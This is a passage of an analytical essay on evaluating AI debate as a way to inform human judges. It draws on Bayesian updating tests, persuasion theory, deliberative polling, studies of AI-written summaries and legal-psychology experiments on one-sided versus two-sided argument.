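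To test whether the score tracks accuracy, they compared it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a credence and the outcome (coded as 1 or 0). Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. For forecasts made by chain of thought, combinations of model and instructions with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than that, and those near 0.04 did worse. In regressions that controlled for factors such as the model and the instructions, a score further from zero was still associated with lower accuracy. They did not establish the link for paper acceptance, perhaps because acceptance decisions are noisy, and the opinions could not be checked against known answers. The main evidence that the score tracks accuracy therefore comes from forecasting, and applying the score to questions of value is an extrapolation.

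There is also a problem with how credences were measured. Instead of the models reporting their own, a separate model, usually GPT-4o, read each transcript as an independent observer and filled in a credence for every step. In the debates, this made GPT-4o much like a debate judge, so the debate scores may describe how a reader responds to a debate at least as much as how the debaters reason. But GPT-4o was instructed to fill in all the credences after receiving the whole transcript. If the ending slightly influenced its estimate for the beginning, the starting credence would partly predict the change, and even a perfect Bayesian would get a positive score. Other models and two human raters gave similar credences, but they did the task the same way, so their agreement doesn't rule this out. Debate judges can avoid this problem if they give each credence before seeing the next speech.

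### Judges who pass without learning anything

A judge who ignores every argument passes all these tests, because the judge's credence never changes and so shows no drift, movement or reduction in uncertainty.

A judge can also pass while changing their mind a lot. Suppose a judge starts every question at 50%, then tosses a private coin and goes to 80% for one answer or the other. The drift towards the consultant is zero, and movement and reduction are both 0.09, the same as for the resident who read the pilot report. Yet this judge is right only half the time. The same could happen to a real judge watching two equally skilled debaters if the judge were swayed by eloquence unrelated to the truth.

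An experimenter can use judges' remaining uncertainty to measure how well informed they are if the judges are calibrated. For a calibrated judge, the remaining uncertainty, which is the average of *q*(1 − *q*) over the final credences *q*, equals the expected squared error, so the method that leaves judges with the least uncertainty is the most informative. The coin-tossing judge isn't calibrated, and would report a remaining uncertainty of 0.16 but have an actual squared error of 0.34, worse than the 0.25 from staying at 50%. The tests can only detect miscalibration, so an experimenter can't use them to confirm that judges are calibrated.

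The movement test also can't detect a bad first step from 50%. When *p* is 0.5, the term (2*p* − 1) is zero, so the step always balances, even if it is unjustified. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a person who always moves from ½ to ¾, which plainly violates the martingale property but would never be detected by their test. Michael and colleagues' judges nearly always began close to 50%, so the test could reveal almost nothing about their response to the opening speeches. The drift test avoids this problem in consultancy because the change is predicted from the consultant's side, not the starting credence. In a debate, an experimenter could predict the change from any randomly assigned feature, such as which answer's defender speaks last.

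Miscalibrated starting views cause the opposite trouble, in which judges fail although they are learning. Suppose judges are 90% sure of claims that are true only 60% of the time. Good evidence will bring their average credence down towards 60%, and anyone who knew about their overconfidence could have predicted it. The Martingale Score will then be negative. With judges who start out underconfident, good evidence will push the score above zero, and what looks like entrenchment will be an improvement. (In He and colleagues' forecasts, a higher score went with lower accuracy, which counts against that explanation there.)

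*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows, roughly, that when two people start with different credences, each expects better evidence to bring the other closer to his own starting view. A doctor who trusts vaccines expects a good debate to bring a sceptic round, and the sceptic expects it to bring the doctor round. Whether a predictable shift counts as bias or as learning therefore depends on whose starting view was nearer the truth, which nobody can check without knowing the answer.

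Random assignment protects the drift test from much of this. When a judge is overconfident, good evidence tends to lower their credence in the consultant's answer if it is the one they favour, and to raise it if it is not. Each case comes up half the time, so the two effects cancel, provided the sessions are equally informative in both.

On questions of value, a stated percentage may not be a probability. A resident who says "70% in favour of the charge" may mean that she favours it fairly strongly, and strength of feeling doesn't have to obey the martingale property. She might reasonably predict that she will like the charge more once she is used to quieter streets. An experimenter could get a real probability by asking how likely she thinks it is that she would support the charge if she knew all the relevant facts and had thought it through. The martingale property applies to that answer,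 although few people have practice in making such estimates. The experimenter could also ask for credences about the factual parts of the question, such as the effect on traffic, and test those.

### When a second persuader forces the truth out

The prosecutor's judge passes every test in this section but is no more accurate than if she had heard nothing. She needs more information, and theory gives some reason to think an opponent would supply it.

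The outcome changes if a defence lawyer who wants acquittals can also commission any investigation. The prosecutor's investigation incriminates 60 defendants, 30 of them innocent, and all 60 face conviction. The defence lawyer gains by investigating further, because he can clear the 30 who are innocent and the other 30 would have been convicted anyway. The judge then learns who is guilty, and her accuracy rises from 70% to 100%.

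Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, generalise this. They compare persuaders who compete with persuaders who collude, larger groups with smaller ones, and opposed interests with shared ones. In none of these comparisons does more competition make the possible outcomes less informative as a set. When two persuaders' interests are completely opposed, full disclosure is the only equilibrium, as long as their payoffs are sufficiently non-linear in the judge's credence. (An equilibrium is a situation in which no persuader can do better by changing strategy alone.)

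The result depends on strong assumptions, which Gentzkow and Kamenica list in a 2016 version of the paper. Every persuader can freely obtain any information, including information correlated in any way with what the others have. None has private knowledge that the judge could infer from what they choose to investigate. The judge is a Bayesian who can process everything without effort, so nobody can hide a good argument among many bad ones. Current AI debates violate most of these assumptions. Two copies of a model share the same gaps in knowledge, the word limits are tight, and the judges are people or weaker models that can lose track.

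Without such assumptions, competition can fail. *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), by the same two economists, shows that competition can produce a more or less informative outcome than collusion would. The condition that guarantees it is no less informative is, in essence, that each persuader can add any further information to what the others reveal. Kartik and colleagues show that when disclosing verifiable evidence is costly, a judge can be worse off with more persuaders, because each discloses less when others disclose more. In a laboratory experiment by Wu and Ye (*Competition in Persuasion*, 2021), two competing persuaders revealed more in total than one did, which gives the optimistic case some support.

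The requirement about payoffs matters for how experimenters reward debaters. A debater rewarded only for winning the verdict has a payoff that jumps when the judge's credence crosses 50%, which is the kind of non-linearity that forces disclosure. If the payoff is simply the judge's credence, neither debater can expect to gain by revealing anything, because of the martingale property, and every outcome is an equilibrium, including silence.

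Michael and colleagues' logarithmic score is worse still in this model. Evidence that is equally likely to move the judge from 50% to 90% or to 10% lowers each debater's expected score from −1 to about −1.7, so both would rather omit it. The human debaters in their study evidently didn't behave like this, since judges were usually right. Those debaters had read the story, and a debater who already knows that the evidence favours their side has good reason to show it. But two AI systems would be closer to the situation in the model if they were unsure of the answer themselves, as they would be on many questions without an answer key. An experimenter can avoid the problem by asking judges for credences and rewarding the debaters only for the verdict.

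## What makes a briefing neutral, and what does comparing debate with it test?

A neutral briefing gives residents information from both sides without an advocate, so it can help to explain the movement after a debate. In the invented city, that movement splits into two parts:

*y*(debate) − *y*(unaided) = [*y*(briefing) − *y*(unaided)] + [*y*(debate) − *y*(briefing)]

10 points = 8 points + 2 points.

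We can attribute 8 of the 10 points to information and the other 2 to the contest between the debaters only if the debate and the briefing contained the same evidence and took about as long to read. Otherwise, the 2 points could come from a single fact that a debater mentioned and the briefing left out.

How much the comparison can isolate depends on what the briefing's author works from.

| The author summarises | What can still cause a gap between debate and briefing |
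|---|---|
| The sources available to the debaters | Choice of evidence, rebuttal, the advocates' wording |
| Only the facts that the debaters cited | Rebuttal, the advocates' wording |
| The whole debate, including the rebuttals | The advocates' wording |

An experimenter could use all three. If votes after the debate differ from votes after the first kind of briefing but match votes after the second, the most likely cause of the difference is the debaters' choice of evidence.

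A gap doesn't show which group voted better, though. A debater may have exposed a flawed traffic study that the briefing's author accepted without checking, or may have alarmed residents with an unlikely story. Anyone who treats the gap as evidence against debate is assuming that the briefing is more trustworthy, so that conclusion depends on how the author wrote the briefing.

### A procedure for writing one

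Organisers of deliberative polls have a lot of practice at writing neutral briefings. In these polls, a random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, receives a balanced briefing, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts who disagree with one another, and then answers the questionnaire again in private. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the briefing papers for America in One Room, a poll that brought 526 American voters to Dallas in 2019. The papers gave the strongest evidence-based arguments for and against each of 47 policy proposals. Experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan advisory committee checked the papers. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organisers also publish the briefing materials, so outsiders can check them for slant.

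An experimenter could adapt this for AI debate as follows:

1. Supporters of each answer nominate sources. The debaters and the briefing's author all work from the combined list.
2. The author has no assigned side and earns the same however the judges vote.
3. The briefing is as long as the debate, so one to match Carro and colleagues' debates would have at most 600 words.
4. Half the judges read the case for the charge first, and half read the case against it first.
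5. Supporters of each side rate a draft for fairness, and the author revises it.

The ratings are useful only if the experimenter separates those of the charge's supporters from those of its opponents. In a Q&A about a later America in One Room event on climate change, the Stanford Woods Institute reports that participants give the briefing materials very high ratings. But if most raters favour the charge, a briefing slanted towards it could also earn a high average. The experimenter would do better to ask each rater which side the draft favours, and by how much. If supporters and opponents each think it leans slightly against them, the two complaints roughly cancel. If both groups think it favours the charge, the author should rewrite it. Omissions are harder to spot than loaded wording, so the experimenter can also ask raters to name the most important fact the draft leaves out.

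Fairness ratings can miss problems that partisans on both sides overlook. Another check is to have two authors write separate briefings from the same list, then assign each resident one of them by coin toss. As with consultants, the share of wrong votes is then at least half the gap between the two groups. If 58% vote yes after one author's briefing and 66% after the other's, at least 4% of the votes are wrong. A small gap would be less informative, since the two authors could both have missed the same thing.

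### Equal space, or space in proportion to the evidence

A neutral author still has to decide how much space to give each side. Equal space can mislead readers when nearly all the evidence points one way. Critics of journalism call this false balance or "bothsidesism". *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (Northwestern University, 2022) reports a study in which such coverage led audiences to doubt the scientific consensus on problems like climate change.

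The BBC and the American broadcaster NPR both recommend the usual remedy for false balance, which is to quote both sides and also tell the audience which side the evidence favors. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether this works, using exact figures for how expert opinion was divided.

In his second study, 393 people each read one economic statement and the percentages of an expert panel who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Two of the four statements had broad support. For example, 93% of the panel agreed, and 2% disagreed, that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards for cars. The other two divided the panel. For instance, 38% agreed, and 36% disagreed, that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs.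 Some participants saw only the percentages, while others also read a short comment from one expert on each side.

The pair of comments made people think experts agreed less on the two near-consensus statements, even though the true percentages were on the same screen. These readers were also less likely to think experts agreed enough to guide government policy. On the two divided statements, the comments made little difference to how much agreement people perceived.

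Koehler found a similar but small effect with film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had given a film a positive, negative or mixed review, and estimated its overall score out of 100. Adding an excerpt from the best review and one from the worst lowered the average estimate for well-reviewed films by 2 to 5 points across three versions of the study. The reduction was largest when participants had to rate each excerpt, which made them pay attention to it.

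These studies measured how much people thought the experts agreed, and were not designed to test whether the comments changed readers' own opinions. They are still relevant to AI debate, because a debate is designed to give both sides equal space. In a debate on the carbon tax, one debater would have half the words to defend a view that 2% of the panel held. The other debater could point out that 93% disagreed with it, but Koehler's readers saw that figure and the comments still affected their judgment. A good rebuttal might do more than a percentage, since it explains why the minority view is wrong, but the studies can't show whether it would because his experts never answered each other.

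The order of the comments affected answers to one question. Readers rated the case for using expert opinion to guide policy at 3.25 on a five-point scale when the supporting expert came first, and at 2.87 when the opposing expert did. This is a good reason to vary the order in a briefing.

Dividing space in proportion to the evidence also has a drawback, because somebody has to weigh the evidence first, and where there is no answer key, that is much of the judge's job. If the briefing's author decides that four-fifths of the evidence favours a congestion charge and divides the space accordingly, residents who then vote yes may only be agreeing with the author. Counting experts is more objective, but an expert's vote on the charge depends on values as well as traffic data.

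A reasonable compromise is to divide space according to the evidence on factual questions and equally on value judgments. If traffic fell in nine of ten cities that introduced a charge, the briefing should say so and not spend half its space on the tenth. No such count can settle how to weigh cleaner air against the cost to a night-shift worker, so equal space is easier to defend there. The experimenter could also write two briefings, one giving each side equal space and one giving space in proportion to the evidence. If votes after the debate match those after the equal-space briefing but not those after the proportional one, false balance in the debate is a possible explanation.

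### What deliberative polls show about information alone

A briefing is a useful comparison only if reading one can change a vote. Experiments with deliberative polls suggest that balanced information alone often changes average opinion very little.

America in One Room can't show whether the briefing papers or the discussions brought voters' views on heavily polarised proposals closer together, because its control group of 844 people received neither. An earlier poll of 133 people in and around New Haven, Connecticut, was designed to separate the two. In *Disaggregating Deliberation’s Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) had half the participants discuss how local towns should share revenue and then whether to expand an airport, while the other half discussed them in the reverse order. For a time, each half had therefore discussed an issue that the other had not. J-PAL, a research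 network that specialises in randomised trials, reports in its summary of the study that discussion drove most of the change in opinion on revenue sharing, rather than the invitation, the briefing materials or casual conversation. The effect on opinions about the airport was smaller, probably because people already knew the arguments.

The largest test took place in Tanzania, which had discovered natural gas reserves worth roughly 15 times its annual GDP. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, polled 2,001 adults about what the country should do with the gas and the money. They showed 702 of them, chosen at random, a half-hour video on the pros and cons of the options. Researchers, industry representatives, civil society leaders and politicians from all three major parties had contributed to the script and approved it. The team then invited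 a random 401 of the 702 to two days of small-group discussions and question-and-answer sessions with experts in Dar es Salaam, and 370 came. Some weeks later, interviewers reached 93% of the original sample by telephone.

The table gives the effect of each treatment, in standard deviations, compared with people who received neither.

| | Video only | Video and deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Support for exporting the gas | −0.02 | +0.27 |
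| Support for saving the revenue | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| Support for cash payments to citizens | −0.01 | −0.29 |
| Support for social spending over infrastructure | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Support for transparency and oversight | +0.02 | +0.14 |
| Knowledge of the gas discovery | +0.13 | +0.33 |

People who only watched the video learned something about the gas, but their average opinions did not change. Deliberation clearly changed opinions on exports, cash payments and social spending, and the result for transparency was borderline. Sandefur and colleagues conclude that "deliberation per se", not information, caused the changes.

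That goes further than the design allows. People who deliberated also spent two days on the subject and heard experts answer their questions, so they received more information as well as more argument. Sandefur and colleagues describe the two groups' gains in knowledge as statistically indistinguishable, but their estimates are 0.33 for the deliberators and 0.13 for the other group, with standard errors of 0.05 and 0.06, so the deliberators seem to have learned more. A gap between an AI debate and a briefing would be just as hard to interpret if the debate were ten times as long as the briefing and introduced new evidence.

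The flat averages also don't prove that the video changed no one's opinion, since viewers may have moved in opposite directions. Those individual changes would be hard to measure because people's answers were so unstable. Someone whose support for exporting gas was one standard deviation above average in the first interview was, other things equal, only 0.007 standard deviations above average in the second. Much of the switching in such data must be noise, or a result of changing from face-to-face to telephone interviews.

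Tanzania's gas policy has no established right answer against which to judge citizens' views, and the two obvious substitutes, the opinions of economists and of Tanzanian elites, conflict on exports. Economists generally thought the country would benefit from exporting its gas, and deliberation moved citizens towards that view. But it moved them away from the elites the team also surveyed, who were less keen on exports than ordinary citizens were. On cash payments, deliberation brought citizens closer to the elites.

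Sandefur and colleagues also ran checks that don't require knowing the right answers. They had assigned people to discussion groups at random, so they could test whether participants moved towards the initial views of others in their group. They found no sign of a pull towards the group as a whole, or towards its male, richer or better-educated members, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. The estimated pull towards the views of the facilitators who ran the discussions is more precise and close to zero. An experimenter could check briefings the same way, by assigning authors at random and testing whether votes move towards the author's private opinion.

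### One explanation, two explanations or the sources themselves

Nobody in the deliberative polls had to defend an assigned answer, and no AI system took part. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compares source material with one-sided and two-sided AI arguments. In the study, 80 people judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Other people had written the claims to fool fact-checkers.

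The participants formed five groups of 16, and each person judged 20 claims. One group had no help, and another read ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia. A third read GPT-3.5's short explanation of whether the claim was true, and a fourth read two GPT-3.5 explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The fifth had both the passages and the single explanation. GPT-3.5 worked from the same passages that some participants read, so the experiment had the shared source list that a fair comparison needs.

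The single explanation was right for 78% of the claims. The table splits people's accuracy by whether the explanation was right. The two overall figures marked "about" are calculated from that split.

| What people read | Accuracy, all claims | When the single explanation was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
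| Single explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both answers | about 69% | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and single explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% |

People who read the single explanation were as accurate overall as people who read the passages, and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people who had no help. Reading explanations arguing for both answers largely fixed this, raising accuracy on those claims from 35% to 56%. It also lowered accuracy from 87% to 73% on the claims where the single explanation was right, because readers had to choose between two plausible arguments. The two-sided explanations did not significantly outperform the passages on either set of claims.

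Si and colleagues didn't match the length of what people read. The ten passages came to about 1,900 words, while each explanation was a short paragraph. The passages were also raw evidence, and a well-written summary of them might have saved time without giving a verdict. With only 16 people in each group, the study could easily have missed modest differences between methods.

The two groups were almost equally accurate, at 73% and 74%, but they made different mistakes. Readers of the single explanation got more of the easy claims right but were much more likely to repeat the model's errors. The same could happen on questions without an answer key, where accuracy can't be scored. Residents could vote 58% yes after a briefing and 60% yes after a debate even if the two methods misled quite different people.

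The percentages are out of date, because Si and colleagues generated the explanations in the summer of 2023 with GPT-3.5, which was a poor advocate. When told to argue that a false claim was true, it sometimes conceded that the claim was false. Of the reasons people gave for their judgments after reading both explanations, 27% mentioned that the two supported the same answer. A debater that keeps to its assigned side would not give judges that help.

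### When an AI system writes the briefing

An experimenter with hundreds of questions will probably want an AI system to write the briefings as well as debate. A system with no assigned side can still be biased, and a slanted summary can shift readers' opinions.

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed mock search results on publicly debated health issues to 2,004 people. The results came with an AI summary stressing benefits, an AI summary stressing harms, or no summary. Compared with no summary, the two summaries shifted readers' attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation in opposite directions. Support for related policies fell by 0.23 standard deviations after the summary stressing harms but hardly rose after the one stressing benefits.

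The two groups of readers therefore ended up about 0.27 standard deviations apart on policy. If opinions follow a bell curve and the public is evenly split, a gap of that size would move a yes-or-no vote by about 11 points, far more than the 2 points between debate and briefing in the city example. People who trusted AI more tended to follow the summaries more closely. But Xu and colleagues slanted their summaries on purpose, so the experiment shows that slant can shift opinions without measuring how often summaries are slanted.

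Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results for everyday summaries in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*. They collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American news articles from the AI features in the Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet browsers. They used language models to rate the political slant of each article and its summaries, and checked this method against human judgments. Summaries were more neutral than the original for about 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones, and stayed neutral for about 95% of neutral articles.

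The toning down was uneven, though. The browsers neutralised 41% of articles favourable to Republicans but only 23% of those hostile to them. For Democrats, the figures were 35% and 33%. Edge softened 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones, while the other two browsers treated the two sides about equally. Xia and colleagues suggest that the party difference may only reflect how the original articles expressed their views. Even so, a briefing assembled from such summaries could lean one way even if each summary was more neutral than its source. Softening the language could also produce false balance on a question where the evidence is one-sided.

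Errors in a briefing also make matching harder. On average, the source article supported 83% of the sentences in a summary and contradicted 2.5%, and the rest could not be confirmed from it. At that rate, a 30-sentence briefing would contain about five unsupported sentences. Most of the errors that Xia and colleagues examined came from loose wording or added background rather than outright invention. But if the briefing adds background that the debaters never saw, the two groups of judges no longer have the same evidence. Somebody should therefore check every sentence of the briefing against the shared source list before any judge reads it.

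The experimenter also has to decide who writes the briefing. If the same model writes it and plays both debaters, its leanings and gaps in knowledge affect both conditions, so any difference in the verdicts is more likely to come from the format. But agreement is then weaker evidence that the verdicts are right, because if the model misunderstands a good study, it will mislead both groups of residents. If a different model or a person writes the briefing, agreement is stronger evidence, but a difference is harder to explain because it may reflect the author's views. Randomly assigning residents to briefings by both kinds of author would show how much of the difference depends on who wrote the briefing.

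## How do people judge after hearing one side, both sides or neither?

Psychologists and legal scholars compared one-sided, two-sided and neutral presentations decades before anyone proposed AI debate. In most of their studies, students or actors argued the case or judges read short written arguments, and no advocate was much smarter than the judge. But some of these researchers controlled the evidence more strictly than AI researchers have, and one group found a way to score judgments without knowing the correct answers.

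### Predicting a vote instead of finding the right verdict

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave students six legal disputes. In one, a drugstore had a union representative arrested for insisting on talking to employees on the shop floor, and he sued for false arrest. Thirty-four students read the background and both sides' arguments, and voted for one side. Another 106 read the background to every case, but saw only the plaintiff's arguments in two cases, only the defendant's in two, and no arguments in the other two. Everyone then guessed how many of 20 people who had read both sides had voted for the plaintiff, and gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true number.

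The correct answer to such a guess is a count of votes, so it can be scored without knowing whether the drugstore was in the wrong. An experimenter could do the same with the city charge by asking residents who had talked to one consultant to predict the vote among residents who had read a debate. Their errors would show how well they allowed for what they hadn't heard, but not whether the debate's readers voted well. If the debate misled all of its readers in the same way, the residents who predicted the mistaken vote would score best.

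The researchers made it easy to allow for the missing side. They told one-sided readers repeatedly that the jurors had read both sides, and that chance had decided which side each reader got. The arguments contained no facts beyond those in the background, and were easy to anticipate from it. Even so, readers leaned towards the side they had read. (The error column converts the published proportions into votes.)

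| What people read | Predicted votes for the plaintiff, out of 20 | Average error, in votes | Width of the 90% range, in votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 10.3 | 4.2 | 10.8 |
| Plaintiff's arguments | 12.3 | 4.4 | 10.5 |
| Defendant's arguments | 9.5 | 3.6 | 10.3 |
| Both sides' arguments | 11.3 | 3.6 | 11.1 |

The gap of 2.8 votes, or 14 percentage points, between the two one-sided groups corresponds to the advocate effect, though the readers were making predictions rather than giving their own verdicts. Both groups had the same facts, so missing facts can't explain the gap. An AI consultant also chooses which facts the judge sees, so it can influence a judge in more ways than these arguments could.

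People who read only the defendant's arguments did as well as people who read both sides, but probably by luck. The published errors imply that the jurors gave the plaintiff just under 10 votes in 20. The other three groups all guessed too high on average, and the defendant's arguments happened to bring their readers' guesses down closer to the actual number.

One-sided readers were also slightly more confident in their guesses. They should have been less confident, because they had to guess both what the other side would say and how jurors would react to it. Their ranges were only slightly narrower, but the difference appeared again in a later experiment with other students (7.9 votes against 8.6). Brenner and colleagues think that confidence depends mostly on how consistent the available information is, and one side's case is more consistent than two opposing ones. Carro and colleagues'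 human judges were more confident after a consultancy than after a debate, which fits this explanation.

Hearing only one side swayed people most in cases where the jurors had split almost evenly, and in cases where other readers rated the two sides' arguments as about equally persuasive. These correlations are rough because there were only six cases. If they hold more widely, consultancy will distort judgment most on close questions, which are the ones people are most likely to want help with.

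Asking people how strong they expected the other side's arguments to be removed more than half of the bias. In the last experiment, 149 students each read one side of two cases. Before predicting the vote, half of them were asked whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger. The predictions of students who read the plaintiff's side and those who read the defendant's side differed by 7.1 votes without this question and 2.7 with it. On average, the students who were asked expected the other side's arguments to be only slightly weaker, so the bias seems to come from not thinking about the other side at all rather than from thinking its arguments are weak.

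AI researchers could use this as a tougher version of consultancy, in which the judge has to estimate the strength of the opposing case before voting. If that cut debate's lead by half, asking the judge one question would provide half the benefit of adding a second AI system. I would not expect the remedy to work as well against a very capable consultant, because a judge who can't imagine the rebuttal can only guess at its strength. The experiment didn't test this, since its readers could work out the missing arguments for themselves.

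### Two pushes in opposite directions

Suppose that each side's case pushes people a fixed distance towards that side, whatever its merits. Someone who reads both cases gets both pushes, so

result after both = result after A alone + result after B alone − result after neither.

For the city charge, this gives 74% + 30% − 50% = 54%. If the two sides' arguments move people equally far in opposite directions, people end up where they would have been with no arguments. The formula has no term for which side is right, so if it fits an experiment's results, the experimenter can explain the two-sided group's judgments without assuming that anyone in it learned anything.

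Brenner and colleagues published averages for each case, so we can test the formula against them. The table adds two cases from an experiment in which 203 students watched videos of actors delivering the lawyers' arguments, for nearly four minutes a side. The entries are predicted votes for the plaintiff, and we calculated the last column from the formula.

| Case | Neither side | Plaintiff only | Defendant only | Both sides | Formula |
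|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written, 1 | 11.8 | 15.1 | 9.2 | 12.1 | 12.5 |
| Written, 2 | 10.3 | 10.7 | 9.4 | 10.5 | 9.8 |
| Written, 3 | 11.3 | 11.7 | 10.8 | 11.1 | 11.2 |
| Written, 4 | 8.3 | 11.4 | 10.9 | 12.0 | 14.0 |
| Written, 5 | 11.8 | 12.8 | 8.6 | 11.7 | 9.6 |
| Written, 6 | 8.6 | 11.6 | 7.9 | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Video, 1 | 13.0 | 13.8 | 7.6 | 9.6 | 8.4 |
| Video, 2 | 9.6 | 11.5 | 7.9 | 10.2 | 9.8 |

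The formula misses by 0.9 votes on average. Each one-sided average for a written case comes from only about 35 readers, so chance could explain even the two misses of about 2 votes. In five of the eight cases, people who got both sides ended within 0.6 votes of people who got neither. In the other three, one side prevailed. For instance, the defendant's lawyer in the first video moved the prediction much further than the plaintiff's lawyer did, and the group that heard both finished 3.4 votes below the group that heard only the background.

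This result is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that hearing both sides informs people, because a perfect Bayesian could show the same pattern. She adds the weights of independent pieces of evidence on a logarithmic scale, so two equally strong pieces on opposite sides leave her where she began. If the question really is close, a well-informed judge should end up there. We therefore can't tell from average opinion whether judges weighed two good cases or two good speakers simply pushed them equally hard in opposite directions.

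Brenner and colleagues' readers may have learned something from the arguments, although in most cases they had barely moved the average guess. People who read both sides were off by 3.6 votes on average in their predictions, and people who read neither were off by 4.2. But part of that gain may have come from predicting the votes of people who had read the same pages.

In written case 4, even the defendant's own arguments raised the number of votes people expected for the plaintiff, from 8.3 to 10.9. This may not be a fluke, because in four experiments on disputes, McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002) found that a case independent raters thought weakly supported one side often made people more confident that the other side was right. A plausible reason is that listeners expect an advocate to use the best arguments available, so they infer from a weak case that there are no better ones. That inference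 is sensible if the advocate is skilled and had time to prepare. It would mislead the judge of an AI debate if the true answer needed a long explanation and the debater defending it had only 100 words.

The formula also assumes that people read the second case as fairly as the first. Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions* describes a study in which Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo tested whether 126 students and 148 prospective jurors distorted new evidence to favour whichever verdict they leaned towards at the time. According to Newswise, 75% of the students and 85% of the prospective jurors did so to some degree, and they did it more when they were more confident in that verdict. In Brenner and colleagues' study, however, the order in which people read the two sides' arguments made no reliable difference. Those arguments were only a paragraph or two long,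 which perhaps gave people little time to start favouring one side.

### The same facts from one speaker or two

In the adversarial system of English-speaking countries, opposing lawyers present most of the evidence, while in the inquisitorial system of continental Europe, the judge does most of the questioning. The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran a series of experiments on the difference. *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (Damaska, 1975) describes and criticises the one they published with Allan Lind in 1972.

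Student judges heard 50 short factual statements about a stabbing in a tavern and decided whether it was lawful self-defence. In the adversarial version, one student, acting as prosecutor, read out the 25 statements that counted against the defendant, and another, acting as defence counsel, read the 25 that favoured him. In the other version, one person read all 50, sorted into the same two groups. The researchers had led half the judges to expect that the defendant was guilty.

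This design compares a debate with a neutral briefing about as cleanly as a design can, because the evidence, length and wording were the same and only the number of speakers differed. The number of speakers made no significant difference to the verdicts of judges with no planted expectation. Judges who expected guilt convicted significantly more often when one person read everything. The gap was widest partway through, when those judges had heard only the damaging half.

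Damaska objects that this doesn't show anything about accuracy, because the researchers had no independent standard for a correct verdict, and the judges who followed their expectation may have been right. The researchers did lack such a standard, but they had planted the expectation themselves, so it had no bearing on the defendant's guilt. If judges were randomly assigned to receive it, at least half the gap it causes between the two groups of judges is error, by the same argument as for the advocate effect.

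An invented example shows how both points can hold. Suppose that with one speaker, 70% of the judges who expect guilt convict, and 50% of the others do. With two speakers, the figures are 55% and 50%. The minimum error falls from 10% to 2.5%. But if the defendant is guilty, the actual error rises from 40% to 47.5%, because the planted expectation happened to be correct. If he is innocent, it falls from 60% to 52.5%. It is good for a procedure to resist an irrelevant influence, but this can make the verdicts in a single case worse.

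Other objections of Damaska's bear more directly on AI debate:

- The judges had to take every statement as true, so the experiment resembled closing arguments more than the testing of evidence. Debaters had no false claims to expose, which is the main thing an AI debater is supposed to do.
- The evidence was perfectly balanced. Damaska compares the judges to the donkey between two equal haystacks, since nothing except the planted expectation could tip them either way.
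- An inquisitorial judge asks the questions, whereas these judges only listened.

His last point suggests a condition missing from the four-way comparison, in which the judge questions an AI system that has no side to defend. This would resemble how people already use chatbots more closely than a written briefing does.

Damaska also proposed a better experiment. Researchers would film a staged crime and list everything a viewer could observe in it. Witnesses would watch the film, and then either a judge or opposing lawyers would question them. The researchers would check the judge's findings against the list. For the city charge, researchers could score residents' beliefs about the factual parts of the question in the same way, but not the vote itself.

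### What opposing lawyers dig up

Advocates also decide how hard to look for evidence. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, asked 104 first-year law students to act as lawyers in a case like the tavern stabbing. The students bought facts from the experimenter, each costing more than the last, and then chose which ones to pass on to the judge. The researchers told partisan lawyers that part of their pay depended on winning. They told neutral lawyers to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and the verdict didn't affect those lawyers' pay. The researchers also controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a lawyer found were favourable, and combined the lawyers' choices in pairs.

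Hearing from two neutral lawyers is similar to getting a neutral briefing, and hearing from two partisan lawyers is similar to hearing a debate without rebuttals. In the table, the first number in each split is the share of facts supporting the side named in the left-hand column.

| Facts the lawyers found | Passed on by two neutral lawyers | Passed on by one partisan and one neutral | Passed on by two opposing partisans |
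|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly split | 50–50 | 60–40 for the partisan | 50–50 |
| One side has 25% | 25–75 | 33–67, if that side has the partisan | 36–64 |

Rivalry did not bring more facts to light in this study, although defenders of the adversarial system had claimed it would. Every kind of pair gave the judge between 18 and 20 different facts, with no reliable differences. Rivalry did change the balance of those facts, which can be explained by how many facts each partisan bought. A partisan with a weak case, facing another partisan, bought 27.5 facts on average, of which about 6.9 would have been favourable. A partisan with a strong case bought only 17, of which about 12.8 would have been favourable. If both passed on only what helped them, the judge would get a split of roughly 35–65, close to the 36–64 that the researchers found.

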